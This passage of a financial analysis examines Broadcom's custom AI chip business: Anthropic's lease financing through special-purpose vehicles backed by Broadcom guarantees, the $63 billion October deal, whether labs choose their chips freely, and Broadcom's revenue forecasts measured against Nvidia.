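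The competition between custom chips and Nvidia's GPUs is the same whichever of these companies supplies the TPUs. A second supplier may even help custom chips by giving Google more production capacity and more bargaining power on price. But it also means that Google's TPU purchases could double while Broadcom's share of them falls.

On the September call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why Google wasn't taking more of Broadcom's chips when Google kept saying it was short of supply. Tan talked about Anthropic and OpenAI in his reply and didn't return to Google. One possible reason Google isn't taking more is that it also buys from MediaTek and Marvell. Another is that Anthropic's TPUs use up factory capacity that Google might have had.

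### How Anthropic leases its chips

Anthropic and OpenAI can't yet pay for gigawatts of equipment out of their own cash flow. In June, Broadcom (2026) announced the AI XPV Platform, a financing scheme with Apollo and Blackstone as its first main investors. It is meant to fund more than 20 gigawatts of XPUs and networking for frontier labs through 2028. Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans for 2026 to 2028 add up to about 22 gigawatts, so the scheme would have to pay for nearly all of them. Tan said Broadcom's other four XPU customers can fund themselves.

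Apollo (2026) led the opening deal, worth $35 billion, which pays for Anthropic's first gigawatt or slightly more. A special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own the equipment, raised the money, bought the chips and leased them to Anthropic. The lease payments go towards repaying the lenders. Quartz (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes three classes of debt:

| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Backed by Broadcom |
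|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying and selling the chips doesn't raise enough to repay the holders of the A1 and A2 notes, Broadcom has to pay them the rest. In a hypothetical case where Anthropic defaulted with $15 billion of those notes outstanding and the chips sold for $6 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion.

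Broadcom's guarantee makes borrowing much cheaper. The A2 notes pay 2.75 percentage points less than the B notes, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Part of the difference is because B noteholders are repaid last, but lenders were plainly relying on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's.

Jack Adair, an analyst at Melius, said on the September call that Broadcom's maximum exposure on this deal was about $29 billion. Broadcom disclosed the same figure in its filing for the quarter to 3 May, in a note on events after the quarter closed. The filing doesn't name the customer, but the date and size match this deal. The exposure starts small, grows as racks go into service, and shrinks as the customer makes payments over five years. That may be why the peak is slightly below the $30 billion of guaranteed notes. In a default, Broadcom could also take over the lease.

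Broadcom's $29 billion guarantee is large, although Thuener described such guarantees as "modest" and low in risk. It is more than the $24 billion of cash Broadcom held at the end of the summer quarter, and about two quarters of its free cash flow. It may also exceed Broadcom's revenue from the deal. The guarantee is well over twice the chip revenue at Rasgon's $11–12 billion per gigawatt, and roughly 1 to 1.5 times the chip revenue at Tan's $20–30 billion.

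The risk is harder to judge. Thuener called it low, citing the labs' growing profitability and the equipment's lasting value. Both reasons would hold if AI demand stayed strong, even if Anthropic lost business to a rival, since the rival might want its chips. But in a general slump in AI demand, Anthropic would be most likely to miss payments just when used accelerators were worth least.

### The $63 billion deal in October

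Adair also asked whether Broadcom would take on a similar exposure for every gigawatt. Thuener had nothing to announce, and said each deal would have its own terms. Broadcom gave a partial answer eight weeks later when it announced, in *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), that another special-purpose vehicle will buy XPUs and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027.

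This time Broadcom is backing an amount equal to the first-lien debt, the loans with first claim on the equipment. That is about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, according to Reuters figures in 황 (2026), *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원*. In June, Broadcom backed about 87% of the debt. Investors now seem willing to carry a somewhat larger share of the risk, although Broadcom's total exposure is still rising fast. The two guarantees together could reach $72.5 billion if they peaked at the same time, more than five quarters of free cash flow at the summer rate. 황 reports that Moody's, the credit-rating agency, warned that several large deals in a short time could increase Broadcom's financial risk.

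The October announcement gives no number of gigawatts. At the price of the June deal, $63 billion would buy less than 2 gigawatts. But if it pays for all 5 gigawatts that Anthropic plans to deploy in 2027, the price is $12.6 billion per gigawatt, close to Rasgon's figure for Broadcom's own content. This second reading is plausible because the June deal covered complete racks, while the October one covers accelerators and networking. Tan had also told analysts in June that Broadcom's business was chips, not racks. If the $63 billion does cover all 5 gigawatts, someone else still has to pay for the rest of each rack.

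By either estimate, most of the money has yet to be raised. The two deals total $98 billion, while Broadcom's content alone for more than 20 gigawatts would cost at least $230 billion at Rasgon's figure and $400–600 billion at Tan's.

Nvidia is also arranging finance for its customers. In August, it announced a plan with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital over the long term. 황 points out that investors in Nvidia's plan are supposed to judge the equipment's value for themselves, whereas Broadcom takes on part of the valuation risk. A likely reason is that used GPUs have far more potential buyers than used XPUs. Apollo and Blackstone are in both companies' plans, so their involvement with Broadcom isn't a bet that custom chips will beat GPUs.

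### Whether labs choose their chips freely

Arya mainly asked how much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's choice of silicon was "truly their choice" and how much a cloud provider or funding partner dictated. He noted that both companies often depend on cloud companies for land, power and buildings, and sometimes on businesses with ties to Nvidia. He also asked why Tan was certain of this business in 2027 and 2028 if others had so much say.

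Tan conceded the point for the short term, since both labs run their models on other companies' clouds. In the long term, he expects them to become hyperscalers "in their own right" (a phrase CRN also quotes), with their own chips and data centres. He said this was already happening with Broadcom's help. He compared the labs to two geniuses in Outer Mongolia who need money for college, and said the revenue they could earn from each gigawatt made them a great investment.

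The June deal partly supports him. Anthropic is getting a gigawatt of TPUs through a vehicle that none of the big cloud companies controls. But Anthropic doesn't own the chips, which are going into sites run by Fluidstack, a data-centre company. It has become less dependent on the big cloud companies by relying more on lenders, Fluidstack and Broadcom.

Tan's answer also leaves out Broadcom's own influence. Arya was worried that funding partners might steer labs towards other chips, but Broadcom is now a funding partner too, and it offers its guarantee only with its own chips. A lab choosing between a GPU and an XPU is therefore also comparing loan terms, and might take the slower chip because it could get the money for it sooner. This makes the orders weaker evidence that XPUs outperform GPUs than cash orders would be. They are still good evidence that XPUs perform well enough, because even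 with cheap credit, Anthropic has to earn the lease payments by selling what the chips produce.

### The forecasts, and what could hold them back

Broadcom expects AI revenue of $58 billion in fiscal 2026, about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. In June, it had forecast only that fiscal 2027 AI revenue would exceed $100 billion, according to MarketBeat.

The fiscal 2027 figure looks cautious. To reach it from the $21.7 billion that Broadcom guided for the autumn quarter, AI revenue would have to grow by about 12% a quarter, compared with 54% in the summer and a guided 30% in the autumn. To reach the fiscal 2028 figure after a year at 12%, growth would have to rise to about 23% a quarter, on a much larger base.

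Tan told analysts that Broadcom had secured the supply for both years and that demand exceeded the forecast. He named three parts that limit how many chips it can ship:

- leading-edge wafers, the discs of silicon on which TSMC makes the chips;
- substrates, the layered boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the system;
- HBM, which Nvidia and other accelerator makers also need.

Broadcom has the most control over its supply of substrates, because it plans to start production at its own plant in Singapore during fiscal 2027. For wafers and HBM, it depends on companies that also supply its competitors.

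The other limit is whether customers will be ready. "We can ship significantly more," Tan said, according to CRN, but he wondered whether customers could use the chips on time. They need land, power and a finished building, and a shortage of ordinary server memory can delay a site that has all three. Tan said he was confident of shipping about $350 billion of AI semiconductors over the two years, but that this didn't require all 30 gigawatts to be running by then. Some of the revenue could therefore come from chips that are still waiting for a data centre, and these shouldn't count in a comparison of who supplies the world's computing power until they are running.

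Even if Broadcom meets its forecasts, Nvidia will probably still have much higher sales. Broadcom's forecast of $115 billion for fiscal 2027 is only slightly more than the $107.6 billion in sales from Nvidia's data-centre business in the three months to October 2026. If Nvidia stopped growing at that point, its data-centre sales would be about $430 billion a year, and the $230 billion Broadcom forecasts for fiscal 2028 would be a little over half of that.

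The plans look far more threatening to Nvidia when measured in power. By the rough conversions used earlier, Nvidia was selling 2 to 4 gigawatts a quarter in the summer of 2026, or about 9 to 16 a year. Broadcom's customers want 20 gigawatts in fiscal 2028, not counting Amazon's chips or the TPUs that MediaTek and Marvell supply. Custom chips could therefore pass Nvidia's 2026 level within two years. Whether they pass its 2028 level depends on how fast Nvidia grows, and its autumn results showed no sign that its growth in dollars was slowing.

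Thuener said Broadcom doesn't intend to update its fiscal 2027 and 2028 forecasts every quarter. Broadcom's results on 9 December will show whether AI revenue reached $21.7 billion and whether the TPU 8i shipped to Google in the volumes Tan expected. They may reveal less about 2028, which depends more on whether Anthropic and OpenAI can keep raising money and finding sites.
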